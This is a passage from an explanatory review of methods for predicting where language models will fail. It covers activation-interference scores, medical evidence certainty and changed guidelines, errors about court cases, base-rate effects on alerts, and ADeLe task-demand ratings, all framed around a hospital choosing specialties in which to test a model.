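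The method assumes that a model represents a concept as one or more directions in its activations. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a model needs to represent many more concepts. It can fit them in by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. In theory, overlap does no harm if only a few concepts are active at once and there is no noise. Lu and colleagues assume that real models are noisy, so two active concepts with similar directions can interfere with each other and make an error more likely.

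They measure similarity with the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The interference score for a combination with n directions is

score = (1/n) × the largest value, over all directions i, of Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|,

where aᵢ is one direction and the sum runs over all the other directions aⱼ. If three directions have cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with one another, the sums are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the score is 0.9/3 = 0.3. For two concepts, the score is simply half the absolute cosine.

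Before calculating the score, Lu and colleagues subtract the part of the activations that many questions share. Suppose a model's activations are just three numbers, (10, 3, 4) for "the author of *1984*" and (10, 4, 3) for "the birth year of George Orwell". Their cosine is 124/125, or 0.99. Suppose also that the 10 appears for every question in the same format, whatever the question is about. Subtracting the average over those questions, (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 3, 4) and (0, 4, 3). Their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, so the score is 0.48.

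Another pair of questions might give (10, 3, 4) and (10, 4, −3). After the same subtraction, the cosine is 0 and so is the score. These scores predict that the model will fail more often on the first combination. Without the subtraction, the scores would be 0.50 and 0.40, and most of the difference between the pairs would disappear. In real models the shared part also varies between groups of questions, so raw scores from different groups are not comparable.

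Lu and colleagues first tested the score on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". They trained small models on 4% to 80% of the distinct commands and tested them on other commands. Commands with higher scores were generally harder, even among commands of the same length. In 11 of 13 settings, the score was more closely related to correctness than counts of the concepts in the training data were. But all the relationships were fairly weak, with the strongest correlation at −0.28.

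The geometry also depended on a model's random starting point, not just its training data. Lu and colleagues trained 75 models on identical data from different starting points. For each model, they ranked all 75 models' scores from worst to best by how well they predicted that model's failures. If the starting point made no difference, a model's own scores would rank 38th on average. They ranked 42nd, a small but statistically significant advantage.

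The second test used two-step questions for which the model could answer each step on its own. Lu and colleagues calculated the score from the model's activations at the end of each single-step question. They measured the forecasts by the area under the precision–recall curve. To approximate this area, one ranks the questions from most to least risky, finds the share of real failures among those ranked so far at each point down the list, and averages these shares. A random ranking gives an area equal to the overall failure rate, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

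| Model | Random order | Interference score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |

For Llama, the correlation between score and correctness was −0.21, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64 if the scores follow bell curves. Without the subtraction step, the result in the table would have been 0.778, slightly worse than a random order.

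The third test was about recalling facts in ten languages other than English. Each combination paired a fact, represented by the activations for the English question, with a language, represented by a set of directions that captured most of the variation in ordinary text in that language. The score could therefore rank facts by risk before anyone had translated the questions. For Llama-3.2-3B, it beat a random order in every language, by margins from 0.06 in Korean to 0.20 in Dutch. With two other models, it beat a random order in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, possibly because that model had learned many facts directly from Chinese text.

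Ranking whole groups of questions, which is what the hospital needs, worked less well. For two-step questions, the correlation between a group's score and its accuracy was −0.61 for Llama. The correlations for OLMo (−0.36) and Qwen (−0.25) were weaker and not statistically significant. Lu and colleagues ranked 20 topics by Llama's accuracy within each of ten languages. The rank correlation with the score ranged from −0.68 in Ukrainian to 0.11 in Vietnamese, and was significant in five languages.

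The method's score uses only activations on the separate parts, but Lu and colleagues chose which layer to measure by checking results on a tenth of the combined questions. The hospital would therefore have to write and mark some combined questions before it could make a forecast. The tests on large models also did not include models that reason before answering. Lu and colleagues suggest that interference may accumulate over the steps of such reasoning, but they have not measured it.

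## Medicine and law: settled guidance and differing base rates

The experiments on combined tasks used questions with definite answers, but many clinical questions lack them because there are too few trials, experts disagree, or a new guideline has replaced the old one. If models fail more often on such questions, the hospital could use the state of each specialty's guidelines to predict where a model will be weak. The law raises a similar problem because it differs from court to court and changes with new decisions.

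### Certainty of the evidence

A systematic review combines the results of all the studies on a medical question, and reviewers usually grade the certainty of each conclusion from high to very low. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) used these grades to check whether models do worse where evidence is weak. They wrote 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose volunteer clinicians review medical evidence. Each question asked how one treatment compared with another on a single outcome. The models received the abstracts or full texts of the studies the reviewers had used, and chose from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, got 62% right.

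Accuracy rose steadily with the certainty of the evidence, but when evidence is poor, the right answer is often "uncertain effect", which the models rarely chose. One question compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for people exposed to coronavirus at school. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the data were consistent with a wide range of effects. All 24 models got this wrong, and DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference".

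Polzak and colleagues also discarded conclusions in which the reviewers had found a difference but were very unsure of it. That probably made "uncertain effect" even more common among the remaining questions with the weakest evidence. Much of the trend may therefore come from the models' habit of giving a definite answer. This habit was hard to change, because when a different prompt told the models to grade the quality of each study, accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

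Accuracy also rose with the share of studies that agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 got 92% right when all the studies agreed and 41% when none did. This result is partly circular, because Polzak and colleagues decided whether a study agreed by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone. Questions that were hard for DeepSeek V3 were therefore likely to count as having little agreement.

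*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) found the same pattern when models answered from memory. On questions from about 8,500 Cochrane reviews, GPT-5 got 76% right when the answer was "yes", 65% when it was "no" and 37% when the review had found too little evidence to say.

These figures allow a rough forecast. GPT-5 averaged about 73% on the questions with a definite answer. If the same rates held in every specialty, it would score about 69% where reviews leave 10% of questions open and about 58% where they leave 40% open. The hospital could count the open questions in published reviews before running any tests. Nobody has yet checked such a forecast against results by specialty.

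Wang and Chen also asked GPT-4o-mini whether evidence supported each of 2,581 recommendations by the American Heart Association. It was right 94% of the time. Of its errors, 81 were on recommendations based on limited data, 20 on those based on expert opinion, and only 3 on those with the strongest evidence. These counts would be less striking if most of the recommendations rested on limited data. Weakly supported recommendations may also be harder to grade, because "yes" and "unknown" can both be reasonable answers.

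### Guidance that has changed

Medical guidelines can drop a recommendation within a year. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug. The 2024 European urology guidelines advised doctors to consider it for some patients with advanced urinary tract cancer. The 2025 edition dropped this advice after the drug lost its American approval for that cancer. A model trained mainly on older text could still recommend the drug and cite evidence that was sound at the time.

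Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, looked for such errors in 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The conclusion had changed for 512 of them, about a third. In 2011, for example, reviewers could not say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help. The researchers put the 512 questions to eight models and marked the answers twice, once against the latest conclusion and once against the previous one.

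Six of the eight models matched the outdated conclusions better than the current ones, but for five of those six the difference was about 3 points or less on a 100-point scale. The models gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time. With three possible answers, random guessing would have produced it about 33% of the time. These results are weak evidence that the models had memorised old conclusions.

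A comparison with the full set of 16,501 questions is more useful for forecasting. On questions whose conclusions have changed, all eight models scored 3 to 13 points lower, when graded against the latest answers, than they did on the full set. Part of the gap may come from a different mix of answers, but a forecaster can look up which conclusions have changed without running a model.

Models also scored lower on questions from reviews published after 2016 than on questions from older reviews. The training text of one of the models, OLMo 2, is public, and the titles of older reviews appear in it more often. New conclusions may therefore be hard for models partly because fewer documents mention them.

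Google researchers found a similar weakness in newer models. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) compared the December 2025 and September 2026 editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. They wrote 630 patient scenarios in which the right decision depended on a revision. Seven Gemini models followed the new guidance 70.9% of the time on average. On 3,200 scenarios about guidance in general, the same models scored between 71.6% and 83.1%. Some of the gap may come from the grading, because the grading program also had a checklist of the specific changes for the revised scenarios.

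Web search raised the average on revised guidance by 4.6 points, and supplying the new edition raised it by 15. When the researchers supplied the old edition, every model did worse than it had without help. The hospital could therefore make its model less accurate by connecting it to an outdated library of guidelines.

In some cases, almost all models give the old rule. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian medical rules. One question concerned a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. All 28 models got it wrong, and 25 of them gave the earlier rule. All 28 answered correctly when given the current text.

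Epstein also sorted 153 wrong answers from ten of the models by origin. About two thirds matched old Australian rules, 22% matched rules from another country, and 12% matched no known rule. Epstein could not classify another 418 wrong answers, so these shares may not hold for errors in general.

### Differences between specialties and countries

To choose two specialties to test, the hospital needs a measure of guideline maturity that works for whole specialties. One simple candidate is the amount of existing guidance. Wang and Chen sorted their Cochrane reviews into 37 areas and found almost no correlation (−0.14) between the number of reviews in an area and accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy ranged from 52% in workplace health and safety to 75% in tobacco, drugs and alcohol, but the workplace figure has a margin of error of about ±14 points because it comes from only 48 questions.

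The number of reviews in an area was a poor predictor of GPT-5's accuracy there, but the number of citations to an individual review was a better one. GPT-5 correctly answered 59% of questions based on reviews with fewer than ten citations and 79% of those based on reviews with more than a hundred. The age of the reviews did not explain this difference. A forecaster could therefore use a source's citation count to predict which questions the model is more likely to get wrong.

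*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) covered more of medicine, with 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines in 24 specialties. The researchers turned each recommendation into a doctor-patient conversation. In one task, eight models had to identify the recommendation in the full conversation. In the other, the conversation stopped just before the doctor applied it, and the model had to reply. The models identified 71% to 90% of the recommendations but followed only 22% to 63%.

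The models' identification rates varied little between specialties, but the rates at which they followed recommendations varied more. Each of the eight models followed fewer than 55% of recommendations in radiology and in thoracic surgery, and the average was highest in preventive medicine. Preventive medicine supplied 10% of all the recommendations, while radiology and thoracic surgery supplied about 1% each. The amount of guidance does not seem to explain the difference, because family medicine was also among the better specialties and supplied only 2%. The dataset records the strength of evidence behind each recommendation, so researchers could use it to test directly whether the certainty of guidance predicts how often models follow it.

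In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models' scores on questions about guideline content did not help identify weak specialties. Each of the ten models answered at least 311 of the 319 questions correctly. But they earned only 29% to 66% of the available points on 852 written patient cases, and 18% to 45% on 365 real laboratory reports that did not state the patient's problem.

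Nine of the ten models did worst on the written cases in obstetrics and gynaecology, with 12% to 26% of the points. The tenth, Baichuan-M4, earned 53% there and did worst in neurology. In *When Cases Get Rare*, obstetrics and gynaecology had been GPT-5.2's best specialty, though on very few questions. The hospital would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the specialty from these two tests.

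Country predicted performance more consistently than specialty did. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 pairs of scenarios from topics on which the American and international editions of their reference work disagree. All seven Gemini models did better on the American version, by 11.1 points on average. In some international cases, a model used local terms, such as the British emergency number, but applied American thresholds for diagnosis or treatment.

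Search raised the international scores by 4.2 points and slightly lowered the American ones. When the researchers supplied the right regional edition for each scenario, the gap shrank to 5.4 points, so about half of the original gap came from not having the local text. A hospital outside the United States could compare its own guidelines with the American ones and expect more errors wherever they differ.

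### Errors about court cases

In law, the closest equivalent of settled guidance is a well-known decision by a high court. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested four models from 2023 on random cases from three levels of American federal courts. They ran more than 800,000 queries, such as who wrote an opinion or which court decided a case. On questions they could check against records, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

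The models made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court and the most about district courts, where most cases begin. Among Supreme Court cases, three of the four models did much better only on the most prominent 10%, measured by citations from other cases. Errors were most common for the oldest and newest decisions and least common for those from 1953 to 1969.

Lawyers could have predicted some of the models' results from which courts they consider most influential. Among the regional appeals courts, the models did well on the influential ones that cover New York and California. But they did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which many lawyers consider the most influential.

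These error rates are now only of historical interest, but their pattern helps explain why models fail. Who wrote a judicial opinion is undisputed and never changes, so errors about it can't come from unsettled law or unclear grading. A more likely cause is a shortage of text about obscure cases, as with rare facts in general.

Deciding whether two cases agree on a point of law takes more legal judgement. On this question, the models did little better than chance, and sometimes worse.

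### Thin text, disputed answers or unsettled guidance

Mature guidance usually comes with more text and clearer answer keys. If a model scores badly in a subdomain with immature guidance, it may have been trained on too little relevant text, the answer key may be wrong or debatable, or the lack of a settled answer may itself cause errors. Each explanation has some support, but none of these audits varied one of the three factors while holding the other two constant.

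The evidence for missing knowledge is strongest in AusClinBench, because Epstein asked every question twice, first alone and then with the text of the rule. Of 791 failures, 86% were wrong answers that became right when the model had the rule. The rules were as settled as guidance can be, since they have the force of law or official policy, but the models answered only 56% of questions about subsidised medicines correctly, compared with 88% of those about immunisation and screening. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, also did worst on medicines, at 79%. A forecast based only on how settled the guidance is would have missed this weakness.

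Missing knowledge cannot fully explain why accuracy differs between specialties. Polzak and colleagues gave their models the relevant studies, and accuracy still ranged from 28% in psychology and neurology to 63% in oncology and haematology. But their models had to weigh the studies themselves. Wang and Chen instead supplied the review's abstract, which states the conclusion, and estimated that GPT-5's accuracy would rise from 68% to 93%.

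Disputed answer keys are a problem where experts disagree. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well a model judges how urgently a patient needs care. A doctor who reviewed the 20 most ambiguous cases agreed with the expert panel's answer in only 6, so a model with the same judgement as that doctor would have scored 30% on them. The doctor agreed with GPT-5.4's answer in 10 cases, and rated the model's description of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in all 20.

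In a study by Zhao and colleagues, three doctors marked the same answers. They nearly always agreed on calculations and agreed least on whether a model had applied the evidence correctly to the patient. A subdomain that consists mostly of such judgements will therefore have noisier scores than one that consists of calculations.

Answer keys also go out of date. One AusClinBench question was about how long a teenager should take antibiotics after rheumatic fever, and its key came from a 2017 review that a 2020 guideline had replaced. Under the old key, 19 of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current answer, and 8 were marked right for giving the outdated one. Recent changes in guidance can therefore make a good model look weak, as well as cause real errors.

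The best evidence that unsettled guidance causes errors by itself comes from five other questions in AusClinBench. The Australian immunisation handbook makes no recommendation on any of them, and the right answer is to say so. Epstein paired each with a settled question on the same topic, so the amount of text available should be similar for both. The models made a recommendation anyway in 82% of their answers to the open questions. They got both questions right in only 23 of 140 pairs. But five questions about vaccines are a small sample, and some models may have been repeating definite advice from another country.

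Two newer studies have designs that could help separate the causes. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) labels claims separately for truth and strength of evidence, and 102 of them are true but contested. It reports that researchers can recover the strength of the evidence from a model's activations but not from the grade the model states. Counting the documents about each claim as well would let researchers compare contested and settled claims with equal coverage.

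*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tests each changed recommendation in three ways, giving the model the old recommendation with the new evidence, the old recommendation alone, or neither. If the model still makes an error when it has the new evidence, missing knowledge cannot be the cause.

### How base rates change the meaning of a positive result

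Guidance affects whether a model gives the right advice about a disease. The base rate affects how much to trust the model when it says that a patient has the disease. Suppose the hospital uses a model that correctly flags 90% of the patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who do not (its specificity). For every 1,000 patients, the results in three clinics would be:

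| Base rate | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)),

where b is the base rate. The model is equally good at telling ill patients from healthy ones in all three clinics, and its overall accuracy is 90% in each. A hospital that compared only accuracy would not notice that five in six flags in the last clinic are false alarms.

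Accuracy changes with the base rate when sensitivity and specificity differ, and it can be misleading. A model with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% is 82.5% accurate at a base rate of 50% and 94.5% accurate at 2%. The higher figure is still below the 98% that a model that never flagged a patient would score at that base rate.

Base-rate variety therefore gives a more exact forecast than the other three warning signs. If the hospital knows the model's sensitivity and specificity from one clinic and the base rate in another, it can calculate what share of the model's flags will be right in the second clinic before using it there. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both clinics, but general practices often see a disease at an earlier and milder stage than specialists do, which could lower the sensitivity.

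The same reasoning applies to stated probabilities. If a model is well calibrated in one clinic, its probabilities need this correction in another:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the disease in the new clinic / odds of the disease in the old clinic).

Suppose one patient in ten has a disease at a specialist clinic and one in a thousand has it at a general practice. Findings that imply a 50% probability of the disease at the clinic imply only a 0.9% probability at the practice. If the case description omits where the patient was seen, a language model cannot tell which setting applies.

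A well-known model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows both the use and the limits of this calculation. Epic, an American hospital-records software company, had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it flagged a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were right. About 7% of hospital stays involved sepsis. If the base rate had been 20%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about a third of the alerts would have been right.

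But the base rate cannot explain the lower AUROC, because AUROC compares ill patients with healthy ones and stays the same when only their proportions change. Something else must have differed, such as the patients, the records or the definition of sepsis. A forecaster who had adjusted only for the base rate would still have overestimated the model's performance in Michigan.

### Ranking subdomains without marked cases

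Hospitals usually have many patient records but few with expert answers, so it would help to estimate a model's accuracy from cases without those answers. Ren and colleagues made such estimates from the spread of a model's predictions.

Ren and colleagues also found that a model's stated probabilities were better at separating its right predictions from its wrong ones on tasks where the model performed well. Doctors who check only the answers with low stated confidence would therefore find those probabilities least helpful in the specialties where the model is weakest.

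A wide spread also doesn't show whether the average prediction matches the base rate. The hospital should take the base rate from its own records rather than from the model's average prediction.

Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tried to rank American cities by how often a model would misclassify tweets from each. They used about 14,000 tweets from 15 cities, which people had labeled as offensive or not. They trained or prompted a model to classify tweets, using examples from one city, and recorded its errors. A second model learned from those errors to predict which tweets the first would get wrong. They then ranked the other cities by their share of predicted errors, without using any labeled tweets from those cities.

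The best predictor, Gemma 3, had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with the true order of the cities, and a Llama model had 0.63. Averaging a model's confidence in its own answers gave 0.25, and a measure of similarity in meaning gave 0.04.

The method did much worse on Amazon reviews in 15 product categories, where the task was to classify reviews as positive, neutral or negative. Llama was again among the best, but its average correlation was only 0.39, and Gemma 3's was about zero. A simple statistical model that counted words reached 0.35, compared with only 0.13 on the cities, so the hospital could not have known in advance which predictor to trust.

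Rammouz and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much accuracy varied. Its standard deviation was 2.8 percentage points between cities and 1.5 between product categories, so small forecast errors could easily put the categories in the wrong order. When they artificially widened the differences in accuracy, the correlations rose from about 0.2 to 0.8. Accuracy often varies far more between medical specialties than it did between American cities, which should make the specialties easier to rank.

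Differences in base rates may also have contributed. Rammouz and colleagues did not measure how the share of offensive tweets varied between cities, so their method may have worked partly by detecting cities with more of the kind of tweet that the classifier got wrong. The Amazon sample had equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative reviews, which would have removed most of that signal if each category was also balanced.

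The hospital could copy the method by marking cases in one specialty and training a predictor on the model's errors there. But the tweets were all judged on the same question, whether a message was offensive, while a model's errors in cardiology may differ considerably from its errors in nephrology.

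## Rating what a task demands

A predictor trained on a model's errors in cardiology may be useless in nephrology if it has learned only which words appear in hard cardiology questions. Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by rating every question on the same scales, whatever its subject. Each scale measures how much of one ability or kind of knowledge a question demands. They described the method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), in a March 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026.

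### The scales and the ratings

ADeLe has 18 scales, which run from 0 (no demand) to 5+. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, picking out relevant information and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge, both everyday and of the natural, social, applied and formal sciences. The last two, atypicality and volume, rate features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

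A written rubric describes each level of each scale and gives three example questions. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(level − 1) could answer a question at a given level, so about one in 100 could answer a level-3 question. Zhou and colleagues did not calibrate the levels on real people, and one of their examples fits the rule badly. They suggest that the Sally–Anne test, which asks where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away, may be level 4 for understanding other minds. By the rule, only about one person in 1,000 would pass it, but most adults do.

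Rating thousands of questions by hand would take too long, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five co-authors rated 50 questions on each scale, three people per question, and discussed any large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, while their agreement with one another before the discussion averaged 0.83. However, these raters helped to develop the method, so they probably understand its rubrics better than outsiders would.

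### From ratings to abilities

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues look at how its success rate falls as the demand on that scale rises. A model might fail a question that needs little scientific knowledge because the question also needs difficult logic, so at each level they keep only questions rated no higher on any other scale. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results and define the model's ability, roughly, as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

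Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding more copies of the level-5 questions would lower its average score without changing this figure.

A model's abilities on all 18 scales make up its ability profile. In the 15 models Zhou and colleagues tested, the knowledge abilities depended mainly on model size. Models trained to reason before answering were better at logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and understanding people. A hospital that chose a small reasoning model to save money should therefore expect more trouble with specialist knowledge than with calculation.

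Because the researchers fixed the scales in advance, a model's profile does not change when they add other models to the comparison. Skills derived statistically from many models' scores can change, and Zhou and colleagues cite two such analyses, done a few months apart, of which one found three skills and the other found a single skill.

Rating a benchmark's questions can also show what it tests. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but its questions varied little in mathematical or medical demands. They varied more in how much they required searching the given information. A good score would therefore be weak evidence that a model can handle harder calculations in nephrology.

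### Atypicality, volume and guessing

Atypicality is a rating of how unlikely it is that a question, or one like it, has appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests. It is the scale closest to training-data density, but it is GPT-4o's estimate rather than a count. It also applies to the question rather than the fact behind it, so an unusual question about a common disease can have high atypicality even though the training data includes thousands of documents that contain the answer.

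Volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, is related to compositionality. Ten simple additions in one question have a higher volume than a single addition, but the mathematics is no harder. Volume does not measure whether one result depends on another, which makes a task compositional in the stricter sense. That dependence would show up, if at all, in the ratings for logical reasoning or for managing several lines of thought.

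To see how much these ratings contribute to forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained assessors with and without them. Assessors that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability had an average AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on held-out benchmarks. Removing these three from the full set of ratings lowered AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. The other scales evidently contain much of the same information, so these results cannot show how much of a model's failure is due to rare or long questions.

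### A forecast from two profiles

Zhou and colleagues give part of the ability profile of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on the output of its larger R1 model. The simplest way to compare such a profile with a question's demands is to apply the item response theory formula, σ(ability − demand), to each scale.

Zhou and colleagues then combine the chances with a kind of average. One version is the geometric mean, which multiplies n chances together and takes the nth root. The table below uses it to combine the chances from three scales for a typical question from GSM8K, the set of mathematical word problems, and one from the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems.

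| Scale | Ability | GSM8K demand | Chance | OlymMATH demand | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | 2 | 92% | 4 | 62% |
| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | 1 | 96% | 4 | 57% |
| Forming new concepts | 4.2 | 0 | 99% | 4 | 55% |
| Forecast (geometric mean) | | | 96% | | 58% |
| Measured accuracy | | | 90.5% | | 13.3% |

The forecast puts the two benchmarks in the right order, but it is 45 points too high for OlymMATH. Multiplying the three chances without taking the root gives 88% and 20%, which is much closer. But this would not work with the full set of scales, because 18 chances of 95% multiply to only 40%.

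The full formula uses all 18 scales and a term for guessing. With the geometric mean, its AUROC averaged 0.74, but its predicted probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points on average. The best version tested had an AUROC of 0.76 and was off by about 11 points. The hospital could use such a formula to rank tasks, but not to estimate failure rates.

Leaving out a relevant scale can also make the ranking wrong. The same model scored 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions that require less reasoning. GPQA requires more knowledge of natural and applied science, which the three scales in the table do not cover, so it was no easier for the model.

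### Predictions for 15 models

A trained assessor can learn how each rating affects a particular model's success. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, for each of the 15 models. They compared these forests with the assessor that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to predict success from the full text.

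In a separate test, they asked GPT-4o only how difficult each question was, from 1 to 5, and trained an assessor on that single rating. The average AUROCs were:

| What the assessor used | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Full text (trained Llama) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
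| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The averages for ADeLe hardly changed between the preprint (0.839, 0.810 and 0.747) and the *Nature* version (0.838, 0.811 and 0.747).

On familiar tasks, the trained Llama did as well as ADeLe, but training it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model. Once the tasks had been rated, the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. ADeLe was also better calibrated. Its probabilities were off by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on held-out benchmarks, compared with 4 and 12 points for the trained Llama.

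A 4-point error is encouraging for a hospital that wants to average the forecasts over each specialty's questions, although an average can hide larger errors on individual benchmarks. The comparison with the single difficulty rating is more worrying, because that rating's performance barely dropped on new benchmarks and came within 0.05 of the full set of ratings there.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for predictions about GPT-4o on familiar tasks. AUROC is a different measure from accuracy, and for GPT-4o it was 0.83 on held-out benchmarks.

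### Why reasoning models were harder to predict

Six of the 15 models reasoned before answering. In Zhou and colleagues' preprint, ADeLe's AUROC for these six was 0.05 to 0.12 lower on held-out benchmarks than on held-out tasks. For the other nine, it was 0.01 to 0.06 lower.

Zhou and colleagues give two general reasons for the lower scores on new material. First, the benchmarks make very different demands. If only the chemistry benchmark contains a certain combination of high ratings, an assessor trained without that benchmark has no examples of the combination. Second, the collection has few extremely hard questions. The best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5, so the assessor had too few clear failures to learn the limits of these models.

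The second reason fits OpenAI's o1, which answered 84% of the questions correctly, but not the smaller reasoning models. DeepSeek's model with 7 billion parameters got 56% right, so the assessor had plenty of failures to learn from, yet the assessor's AUROC fell by 0.11. For two ordinary Llama models, which got 46% and 65% right, the AUROC fell by 0.01 and 0.03.

Another possible reason is that reasoning training changes which demands matter. Logical reasoning was the second most useful rating for predicting the Llama models but not among the top ten for the DeepSeek ones. If the demands that cause a reasoning model to fail vary more between benchmarks, a pattern learned on some benchmarks would transfer badly to others.

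For the six reasoning models, the 19 ratings were hardly better than the single difficulty rating, with average AUROCs on held-out benchmarks of 0.70 and 0.69. For the other nine models, the averages were 0.77 and 0.68. Today's leading models all reason, so the hospital might get nearly as good a forecast by asking a model only how hard each question is.

### Finding a zone with few errors

The hospital may not need a good forecast for every question, because it could let the model answer only those it is very likely to get right and send the rest to doctors. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi et al., 2025) scores pairs of models and assessors for this use. It sets a tolerable error rate and measures how many questions the assessor must reject to stay within it.

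Suppose a model would answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the hospital tolerates errors in 5% of the answers it uses. If the 600 questions that the assessor rates most likely to be answered correctly include 30 errors, the hospital can use those 600 answers and must reject the other 400. With a better assessor, it might have to reject only 300. A model with a lower average score could also be more useful than a stronger one if its errors were easier to predict.

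The forecasts in Zhou and colleagues' study suggest how large such a zone can be. On familiar tasks, ADeLe gave o1 at least a 90% chance of success on 8,926 of the 16,108 questions, or 55%. The forecasts were well calibrated, so fewer than one in ten of those answers should be wrong. At the same threshold, the zone covered 35% of the questions for GPT-4o and less than 1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

On unfamiliar material, the zone would probably be smaller or contain more errors, since ADeLe's AUROC for o1 fell to 0.71 on held-out benchmarks. The hospital would have to grade some cases from each specialty to check that the error rate in the zone was still acceptable.

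### Matching profiles to jobs

Much real work does not come as written questions that a model can rate. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, therefore asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each of 18 capabilities was for their work. The capabilities, which the researchers drew up themselves, cover memory, self-control and planning, understanding of objects and space, and communication. The researchers also rated benchmark questions on these capabilities, in the same way as ADeLe, and used the results to build profiles of six AI systems.

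A system's suitability for a task depends on how strong it is in the capabilities that matter most. The employees can judge which capabilities matter because they know what their work requires, though they may know little about what an AI system can do. However, a capability's importance is different from the level of it that the task demands. Suppose three capabilities have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a system's levels are 4.5, 4.5 and 1. Its weighted average is 3.8, which looks good, but it will fail if the task needs level 3 of the last capability. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not test whether a system meets such a threshold, and they recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot.

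They also found that different workplace activities relied on much the same core capabilities. If the same is true of medical specialties, their importance ratings would be similar and would do little to identify the weakest two.

### Objections to the ratings

Prunty and colleagues argue that using one language model to rate questions for another isn't circular, because the rater only applies rubrics that people wrote. Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing raters. The average AUROC on held-out benchmarks was 0.74 when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating, almost the same as with GPT-4o, and 0.71 with a much smaller Llama model. GPT-4o was the easiest model to predict on familiar tasks whichever of the three did the rating, so this was probably not because it had rated the questions itself.

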